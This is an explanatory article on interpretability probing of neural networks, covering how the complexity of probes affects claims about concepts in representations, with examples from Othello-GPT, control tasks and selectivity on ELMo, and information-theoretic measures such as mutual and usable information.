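# Penalizing the complexity of maps from neural network internals to human concepts

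## Probes, maps and why a powerful enough one finds any concept

The intermediate results of a neural network's calculation are lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers look for human concepts in those numbers, such as the tense of a sentence, the position on a game board or the truth of a statement. Since the numbers come without labels, every such finding depends on a map, a function that takes the network's internal states and returns the concept. A simple map that works suggests that the network had already done most of the computation needed to identify the concept. A complex map may have done that computation itself, and a map of unlimited complexity can find almost any concept in almost any network, including one that has learned nothing. Researchers who study language models, causal explanations of networks and AI alignment have therefore proposed ways to penalize complexity,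 so that a match counts for less when the map is more complex.

Neural networks compute in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes new numbers on. Researchers call these numbers activations. The vector of activations at a layer for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer.

The most common kind of map is a probe, a classifier that a researcher trains on frozen representations to predict a human-labelled property. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes f_l(x) for the representation of an input x at layer l of a network f, and g for the probe that maps f_l(x) to a property z. Training changes only g. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. For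 a representation h, it computes softmax(Wh + b), where W holds the weights and b holds the constants. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, for example softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This non-linear step lets the probe pick out combinations of activations that no weighted sum can separate.

### A probing experiment on a board game

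In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flipping the opposing discs they enclose in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. The network received each game only as a sequence of move names such as "A4", without the rules or a board, and learned to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. A copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on games with that opening, so memorized games cannot explain the result.

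Li and colleagues then tested whether the network tracks the board. They ran games through it and recorded the 512 activations that each layer produced after a given sequence of moves. They paired each set of activations with the true state of a tile (empty, black or white), trained probes on 80% of the pairs and counted errors on the remaining 20%. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about half the time. As an untrained-network baseline, they ran the same analysis on a copy of Othello-GPT with its random starting weights, which had learned nothing. The error rates at the seventh layer were as follows.

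| Probe | Random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| MLP | 26.2% | 1.7% |

Linear probes never got below 20% error at any layer. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely reduced the error on the random network but removed nearly all of it on the trained one, so training must have changed what a probe could extract from the activations. Li and colleagues then ran an intervention test. They edited the activations until the probe's output was a different board, and the network's move predictions changed to match that board.

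### What a lossless representation allows

An error rate of 1.7% would have been much harder to interpret without the random copy. The moves of a game determine the board, so if no two games share a representation, some map can recover the board without error. It identifies the moves from the representation, then replays them by the rules. That map would succeed on the random copy too, and all the knowledge of Othello would be in the map.

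Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that when a representation is a lossless encoding, "a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can ...". Hewitt's companion article, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares the representation to a camera. One can train a network to classify a camera's photographs, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to classify images.

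*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves losslessness for decoder-only transformers, the family that includes Othello-GPT and most large language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final representations is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. One can construct weights that give the two prompts different representations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore give the two prompts the same representation with probability zero. This remains true after training, because gradient descent steps cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero.

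*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the proof does not strictly cover real networks, because they store numbers with finite precision. Experiments on real networks are still consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same representation, and coarse rounding of the weights produced no collisions either. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the activations of the language model GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm reruns the network on one candidate token after another until the activations match, so the map from activations to text contains the entire network.

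### Counting maps against labellings

A good fit means less when more maps were available to produce it. For example, if a concept is either present or absent in each of 1,000 inputs with distinct representations, there are 2^1000 possible ways to label the inputs. Suppose we choose a language for describing maps before seeing the labels. At most 2^k maps have a k-bit description, and each map produces exactly one labelling, so these maps can produce at most 2^k of the 2^1000 labellings.

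Suppose that coin tosses decide the labels, so that they have nothing to do with the network. A given map matches all 1,000 of them with probability 2^-1000. The probability that at least one map matches is no greater than the sum over all the maps:

2^k × 2^-1000 = 2^(k-1000)

For k = 100 the bound is 2^-900, so someone who finds a 100-bit map that fits can dismiss coincidence and conclude that the labels and the representations are related. For k = 990 the bound is 2^-10, about one in a thousand, which is still good evidence. At k = 1,000 the bound reaches 1 and excludes nothing. A map somewhat longer than that can be a lookup table that identifies each input and gives its label. For every labelling there is a table that fits, so finding one is guaranteed and gives no information about the network.

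An imperfect map needs an even shorter description for its accuracy to be meaningful. About 2^469 labellings differ from a given one in at most 100 places, so the chance that some k-bit map reaches 90% accuracy on coin-toss labels is at most about 2^(k-531). A map with 90% accuracy therefore needs a description well under 531 bits.

Ordinary probes are large by this standard. A yes/no linear probe on Othello-GPT's 512 activations has 513 adjustable numbers, or 8,208 bits at 16 bits each. It can fit any labelling of 513 inputs, provided that their representations do not all lie in one hyperplane. Alain and Bengio (2016) warned in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that a probe with enough features to fit random labels would give meaningless measurements. More data helps, because the bound becomes 2^(k-n) with n labelled examples, so an 8,208-bit map is short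 when there are a million examples.

Testing on held-out examples, as Li and colleagues did, also exposes a map that has memorized coin-toss labels, since a memorized table has no entries for new inputs. But a map that replays the game can still pass this test. The moves in Othello determine the board by a rule, and a probe with enough capacity and examples could learn that rule from the labels and apply it correctly to new games. The length of the map also matters here, because a short map has little room for the rules of Othello. If a short map returns the correct board, most of the calculation must have happened before the map was applied.

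### Computable, accessible, used

A probing result can be used to support three claims of very different strength, and early papers often did not distinguish them. Belinkov found that these papers took high probe accuracy as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining those terms.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be computed from the representation. If the representation is lossless, this is true of every concept that the input determines, even those the network has learned nothing about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore distinguishes between properties that can be computed from a representation and properties that the representation encodes.

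A more interesting claim is that the concept is accessible, meaning that a map from some restricted family can read it from the representation. By the data processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, but a concept can become more accessible even as information is lost. When Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time.

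The strongest claim is that the network uses the concept, meaning that its output depends on that part of the representation. Accessibility does not establish this. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes could read the board from a one-layer Othello network, but the network did not rely on that information to choose its next move. A four-layer network did. Belinkov's review cites a similar result from Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property from the resulting representations.

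### Linear or non-linear

Alain and Bengio chose linear probes to measure accessibility. The last layer of a classifier is itself linear, so a linear probe at an earlier layer shows how far the network has already brought its input towards a form the last layer could handle. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local solution, and a poor score reflects the representation more than bad luck in training the probe.

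The case for non-linear probes is that a network need not store concepts in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks with 100,000 training sentences each, enough to train multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probes in case the sentence vectors held the properties non-linearly. On a network trained to translate English into French, an MLP probe identified the tense of the main verb in 89.5% of sentences and a linear probe in 87.8%. For the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, a harder property with eight possible answers, the MLP probe was right in 51.7% of sentences and the linear probe in 45.7%. The wider gap may mean that the network stores tree depth non-linearly or that the MLP probe did some of the parsing, but the accuracies are not enough to tell which.

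Both sides were partly right in the later case of Othello-GPT. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and the linear probe but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, slightly higher than an MLP probe's accuracy with the old labels. The network tracks whose disc is on a tile. To get the colour, a probe must combine ownership with whose turn it is, because a tile is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. This rule is an exclusive or, which a probe with a single hidden layer can compute from those two facts but a weighted sum of them can't.

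In the 2022 experiment, a simple map existed for a concept slightly different from the one tested. Anyone who had trusted only linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the network had no good representation of the board. A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence against a simple map to the concept as the researcher stated it, but much weaker evidence against simple maps to closely related concepts.

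### What an untrained network can already do

Layers with random weights can preserve information about their input and even make it easier for a linear probe to read. Before Alain and Bengio trained their network to recognize handwritten digits, its random layers already reduced a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. A linear probe can therefore do better on one layer than on the layer before it even if the network has learned nothing.

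In Conneau and colleagues' tense test, the probe scored 89.5% on the trained translation network and 89.2% on the same architecture with random weights, so learning to translate had added almost nothing that the probe could detect. The random network still had some learned information, because Conneau and colleagues fed it word vectors from an earlier round of training. Averaging those vectors alone gave 89.1%, partly because the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences. A baseline is informative only if the experimenter says which parts of the network have random weights.

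*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers treat the randomized network as a null hypothesis and count a result as a finding only if it beats that baseline. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon detected responses to photographs of people. In the paper's own example, a simple probe used the activations of a randomly weighted version of the language model BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews, and predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable. The paper adds that when several explanations fit the data equally well, the risk of settling on a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the set searched, which is the counting argument in statistical terms.

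Beating the baseline shows that training changed what a particular probe can extract, but not whether the trained network had computed the concept or had only put its input into a form the probe could use more easily. In Othello-GPT, the linear probes of Nanda and colleagues make the second explanation hard to defend, but most concepts have no such clear result. As Hewitt points out in his article, the baseline also doesn't directly measure what the probe can do by itself. Control tasks measure this by keeping the trained network and replacing the labels with random ones.

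## Control tasks and selectivity

An experiment with untrained networks showed why researchers needed to measure the probe itself. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word, on tasks such as translation and predicting the next word. They trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to identify each word's part of speech. With all the labelled data, a probe on an untrained LSTM was right for 93.8% of words, compared with 97.0% for a probe on the best of the trained LSTMs. Always choosing a word's most frequent tag was right for 89.9%. With 1% of the labelled sentences, the probe on the untrained LSTM was right for only 74.5% of words, below the 81.8% from choosing the most frequent tag, while the probe on the best of the trained LSTMs still reached 94.8%.

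Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe on the untrained network was identifying nearby words and memorizing the tags that went with them. They tested this by training probes to name a neighbouring word from the activations, and probes on the untrained LSTMs did better than those on all the trained ones. Hewitt and Liang then designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize.

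### How to build a control task

A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as a real task, but its labels are random. The randomness applies to word types, meaning distinct words in the vocabulary, and not to tokens, the individual occurrences of a word in text. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang used a set of 45 tags. For each word type v, they drew one tag C(v) at random, with each tag as likely as it is in real text. They then gave that tag to every token of the type:

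f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

For example, if the tag drawn for "run" is "preposition", then "run" counts as a preposition in both "a morning run" and "they run home". Grammatical information in the representation doesn't help a probe predict these tags, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing that word's tag.

Each word type keeps one random tag, so whatever the probe memorizes in training is still correct in the test sentences. If every token got a new random tag, every probe would score at chance on new sentences.

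The second real task was to find each word's parent in the grammatical tree. In "the dog barked", the parent of "the" is "dog". The label is the parent's position, so the possible labels depend on the length of the sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours, with equal probability: attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

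No probe can know the random label of a word that was absent from its training data. If a share u of the test tokens belongs to such words, and guessing is right with probability c, the highest accuracy a probe can expect on the control task is

(1 − u) + u × c

With u = 3% and c = 10%, the ceiling is 97.3%. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the control task.

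### The experiment on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model trained on 5.5 billion words, with two LSTM layers on top of word vectors that it computes from spelling. They took labels from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists have annotated with grammatical structure, and used 39,832 of its sentences for training. For grammatical parents, they used a bilinear probe instead of a linear one. It scores each pair of words by multiplying their two vectors through a learned matrix. These are the results on ELMo's first layer, in percent, with selectivity in percentage points.

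| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Parent | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Parent | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

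On parts of speech, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The small gain could easily come from the larger probe's greater capacity to memorize. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right by memorizing them. At predicting each word's parent, the MLPs were 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about sentence structure may be available only to a non-linear probe.

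Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorize, but a probe that can memorize random tags may not need to memorize the real ones if they follow a pattern in the representation. The linear probe's accuracy therefore can't be split into 26.0 points from ELMo and 71.2 from the probe. Treating selectivity as ELMo's share of the credit would also make no sense for the selectivity of −0.7, since a share can't be negative.

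Several restrictions made probes more selective. Cutting the hidden layer of the one-layer MLP from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy on parts of speech from 92.8% to 80.6%, but its real accuracy only from 97.3% to 97.2%. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the same probe's selectivity on parents from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its real accuracy by 1.8 points. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity on parts of speech, presumably because a general pattern takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary tags. On parents, it reduced real accuracy too much to be useful.

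Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help MLPs. At a rate of 0.4, the selectivity of the one-layer MLP on parts of speech fell from 4.5 to 4.1. A likely reason is that dropout discourages patterns that fail on new data, whereas a memorized list of words and tags works just as well on new sentences. Dropout did help the bilinear probe, whose selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the value without dropout, but its table of results gives 6.6.)

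The linear and MLP probes also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suggest, but did not test, that the MLP combined two features that ELMo represents separately, "looks plural" and "is a name".

### Comparing layers and networks

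Earlier studies found that probes identify parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers to an untrained LSTM that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
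| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

A linear probe is 0.6 points less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1 but 5.4 points more selective. Its control accuracy falls from 71.2% to 65.2%, so it has more trouble recognizing individual words at layer 2. Since a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, the probe's higher accuracy on layer 1 may come from that clue rather than from a better representation of grammar.

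The untrained LSTM is a clearer example. An MLP probe scores 97.1% on it, slightly higher than on layer 2, but also memorizes random tags from it much more easily. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on layer 2 reach a similar accuracy with less help from word identity, so they must rely more on something that ELMo learned. Accuracy alone would suggest that layer 2 had learned nothing about parts of speech.

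The evidence from grammatical parents is weaker. The MLP's selectivity rises from −1.0 at layer 1 to 1.4 at layer 2, but the bilinear probe's falls from 6.7 to 6.2, and both probes lose at least 3 points of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective with every probe on both tasks, but their figures for the bilinear probe contradict this.

These comparisons keep the probe fixed and change the representation, so control accuracy must depend on both. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) confirmed this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. An MLP probe got 69.6% of random tags right on the trained network but 45.7% on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's score fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. A representation can therefore make control tasks much easier or harder to learn, although Hewitt and Liang had described them as learnable only by the probe itself.

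Because of this, selectivity can rank methods misleadingly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan also tried a method without a separate probe, training a series of artificial input vectors to make GPT-2 itself output the part of speech. Its selectivity was 19.8, the lowest of the three methods, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random network it identified only 13.1% of real parts of speech, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP identified 47.9%. By the untrained-network baseline, it was therefore the least able of the three to learn the task by itself. A plausible explanation is that the trained inputs used GPT-2's own ability to associate words with labels, raising the method's control-task accuracy and so lowering its selectivity.

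### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the information in a representation. They also object to the design of control tasks.

They point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves a control task as well as anything can. It returns the tag that a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. They see this as a sign that the task is trivial and unlike natural language. But a control task is supposed to measure memorization, so a perfect memorizer should be able to solve it. The more serious problem is that memorizing single words is only one way for a probe to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the representation.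 It could also memorize combinations of neighbouring words, as Zhang and Bowman suspected, or learn a general rule, such as the one that turns a list of Othello moves into a board. A control task with one label per word detects neither, so a probe with high selectivity may still have worked out much of the answer itself.

Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so only the real task requires context. This matters little for parts of speech because most words have one dominant tag, which is why Zhang and Bowman could tag 89.9% of words correctly by giving each word its most frequent tag. It matters more for parents, which depend heavily on the rest of the sentence, so a probe can do better on random labels than on real ones even if the representation contains a good deal of grammar.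 Selectivity can help to choose between probes on one task, but a selectivity of 26 on parts of speech and 6.6 on parents does not mean that ELMo represents parts of speech four times as well.

Their last objection is that memorization is part of knowing a language. People have to learn the meanings of words one by one, so "why should we punish memorization?" The answer depends on whether the network or the probe does the memorizing. If a network has learned that "of" and "with" are prepositions, their vectors may share a feature that a probe can use for both. If the vectors have nothing in common except that each identifies its word, the probe has to memorize both tags. Control tasks measure how well the probe can memorize. The objection would succeed against choosing probes by selectivity alone, since a probe too weak to extract much could still be the most selective. Hewitt and Liang also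 require high accuracy on the real task.

Underlying these objections is the claim that there is no real difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply with a formula for a probe's cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for giving the correct label a low probability:

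loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before seeing the representation R. I(T; R) is their mutual information, the number of bits that R reveals about T to a reader with unlimited computing power. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones, p. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits the true probabilities well.

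Subtracting the real loss from the control loss cancels the probe's error if the probe fits both tasks equally well. Nobody can check this condition directly, because computing the KL terms requires the true probabilities. Zhu and Rudzicz also assume that the random labels are independent of the representation. This is false for labels attached to word types, because identifying the word from its representation is enough to determine its label. The mistake does not affect comparisons between probes on the same representation, because the extra term is the same for every probe.

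### Control tasks on large language models

Control tasks are still common in research on large language models. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used labels attached to word types to follow 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Control scores hardly changed during training, so selectivity mostly rose and fell with the real score.

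Selectivity was negative throughout training in both models for two grammatical properties, a word's distance from its parent and its depth in the tree. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily recognize a word in these models, while the two properties depend more on the sentence than on the word. Selectivity nevertheless rose steadily, so the representations were becoming more useful for both properties. Negative selectivity therefore does not prove that a concept is absent.

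The subtraction failed in another way on the five concepts about how often words and word sequences occur. The training and test data for these concepts had no words or sequences in common, so memorizing the training data did not help the control probe at test time. Its score, R², was negative, meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Subtracting this score was meant to penalize memorization, but it raised selectivity above the real probe's own score.

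Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) left out the control task for this kind of reason in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They trained linear probes to read how often a letter occurs in a word, with no word in both the training and test data. This rules out the probe succeeding by memorizing the answer for each word more directly than selectivity does, but the probe may still have done some of the counting.

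Other researchers assign random labels without tying them to word types. Barez and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way classification, and probes on 13 language models then scored between 32.6% and 34.1%, which is about chance. With the real labels they scored between 69% and 91%. The paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels. But with shuffled labels, even a probe with a million hidden units should score about 33% on new examples. The test can reveal mistakes such as test examples leaking into the training data, but it gives almost no information about how much the probe itself contributes to its accuracy.

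Many concepts studied in large language models, such as whether a statement is true, are properties of a whole sentence or conversation, which may appear only once in the data. To build a useful control task for such a concept, a researcher has to find something else that repeats in the data and that a probe could exploit. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021) did this for a property of a word's context by giving identical contexts the same random label.

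In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) based their control tasks on position in a model's written reasoning. They recorded the model's activations at each step and copied them, one step at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then used linear probes to predict from the activations whether the copy would produce the correct answer. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gave every position a fixed random label. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which left only each position's success rate to learn.

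Mehrafarin and Konstas scored probes by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probes scored 0.836, the fixed-label controls 0.615 and the shuffled-label controls 0.552. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. These controls are much more informative than shuffling all the labels, but they rule out only the one shortcut their designers thought of.

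A probe may also use surface wording as a shortcut. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training, by comparing two sets of questions. The sets may also differ in style, so the paper requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences, in addition to a task with random labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly trains a classifier on short strings of characters from the text, without using the model's activations.

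A control task with random labels can't show whether a probe has learned something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes to detect objects such as horses from the activations of an image classifier. They then trained a second probe for each object to accept images that the first had wrongly accepted and reject others. Across 148 objects, the second probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probes, although none of the second probes' training images contained the object. Both kinds of probe were linear and had the same number of weights and training examples, so they would have scored similarly on a control task with random labels, and the second probes would have seemed almost as selective as the first.

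## Information that is present and information that can be used

The case that Pimentel and colleagues make for using the most accurate probe has three steps:

1. Probing aims to find out how much information a representation R contains about a property T. The natural measure is the mutual information I(T; R).
2. Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information.
3. The better the probe's predictions, the closer the bound is to the true value.

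The lower bound comes from the definition of cross-entropy. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The last term depends on the true probabilities p(t | r), which nobody knows. A probe supplies its own probabilities q(t | r), and its cross-entropy is the average of −log q(t | r). Since −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q), this average splits in two:

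cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL term, the probe's own error, is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(T | R), and therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

Pimentel and colleagues estimate the uncertainty about English parts of speech at 3.61 bits per word. Their probe on BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore contain at least 3.38 bits about the part of speech, apart from sampling error. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 1 bit would have established only 2.61 bits. The argument follows mathematically once mutual information is accepted as the measure, so an opponent has to reject that measure.

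### Why the embeddings add no information

Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove a theorem that makes mutual information seem strange to measure. They assume that no two sentences have the same embeddings, which are the vectors that BERT computes for a sentence's words. They consider a match infinitely unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors.

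The proof applies the data processing inequality twice, since no function of a variable can be more informative than the variable itself. Let S be the sentence:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first inequality holds because the embeddings are a function of the sentence. The second holds because each set of embeddings belongs to only one sentence, so the sentence is also a function of the embeddings. The two ends of the chain are equal, so the embeddings contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language and nothing about BERT.

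A proof by Nikolaou and colleagues has since made the assumption much more secure for the decoder-only models it covers, but BERT isn't one of them. The proof also covers random weights, so an untrained language model contains as much information about syntax as a trained one by this measure.

Comparing BERT with a baseline does not avoid the problem. Pimentel and colleagues define a control function c, which removes some of the information in a representation. Theirs identifies the word from its BERT vector and returns a context-free vector for that word, the same in every sentence. They call the information lost in this step the gain:

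gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

By the data processing inequality, the gain can't be negative. With perfect probes it equals I(T; S | W), the information that the sentence S adds about a word's label T once the word W is known. This again measures a property of the language, how much context matters for parts of speech, and is the same whichever network produced the vectors.

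### BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT on two tasks, identifying parts of speech and labeling the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, such as subject or object. The baseline was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector learned from text. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. These are the estimated gains, as percentages of the total uncertainty H(T).

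| Language | Part of speech | Grammatical relation |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| English | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Marathi | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Urdu | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Czech | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Telugu | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Indonesian | −0.8 | 8.6 |
| Basque | −2.0 | 3.1 |
| Finnish | −2.0 | 2.2 |
| Tamil | −3.5 | 1.6 |
| Turkish | −4.2 | 1.2 |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five languages, and its largest gain on grammatical relations was about 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does. But the percentages understate the gains, because fastText had already removed most of the uncertainty. For English relations, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so context removed more than half of what remained.

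The six negative gains contradict the theory, which says that a gain is at least zero. The reason is that each probe adds its own error to the estimate:

estimated gain = true gain + KL(fastText probe) − KL(BERT probe)

The estimate is negative if the probe on BERT is further from the true probabilities than the probe on fastText by more than the true gain. The Turkish estimate was −0.13 bits, so the BERT probe's error must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's, again ignoring sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. The case for using the most accurate probe is also weaker here, because the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound.

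A second baseline in the same experiment raises more doubt about whether the probes measured mutual information. It represented each word by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the word's position and 0 everywhere else. Since a word determines its fastText vector, the one-hot vector must contain at least as much information about the part of speech. But the probe did worse on one-hot vectors in all eleven languages. In Tamil it left 1.57 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.47 for fastText. The estimates ranked the two in the wrong order because they partly measured how easily a probe could learn from each kind of vector.

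Zhu and Rudzicz expected selectivity to agree with gain when it is calculated from cross-entropy, because the two then have the same kind of error. They compared them on more than 10,000 probe settings and report close agreement, although the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. They count this as agreement because the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were about as weak.

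Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a network may make syntax easier to extract, and recommend that researchers rigorously define "ease of extraction". The prompt-recovery experiment of Nikolaou and colleagues gives an idea of how much ease can vary when the information is fixed. Their algorithm took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidate tokens in random order took more than an hour, and an earlier gradient-based method recovered none of the prompts. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that losslessness guarantees a single correct answer, and that the difficulty is in computing it efficiently.

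### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the reader with unlimited computing power, which mutual information assumes, by one who has to choose a function from a stated set V, called the predictive family. Each function f takes an observation x, or no observation (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the family can reach, or come arbitrarily close to:

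H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in loss that the observation makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The family must also allow the reader to ignore the observation, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. This condition ensures that usable information is never negative.

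Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with messages encrypted by RSA, a public-key cipher. A reader with unlimited computing power could derive the private key from the public key and decrypt every message. The encrypted text therefore has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text does.

Suppose the label is whether a message orders an attack, and half of the messages do, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If V contains ordinary text classifiers, none can do better than guessing from the encrypted text, so the usable information is about 0. After decryption, a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the usable information is at least 0.85 bits. Decryption increases the usable information without changing the mutual information.

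This is possible because restricting the family removes a step that the data processing inequality depends on. Let t be the decryption function and f a classifier for plain text. A reader who has only the encrypted text x can match f's performance by applying t and then f, as long as the combined function f(t(x)) is in the family. An unrestricted family contains every such combination, so processing can never help. Decrypting the text first can help when the family contains only text classifiers, because f(t(x)) is then not in it.

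An unrestricted family also gives back mutual information exactly. For each observation x, the expected loss of a function f is

H(Y | X = x) + KL(p(· | x) ‖ f[x])

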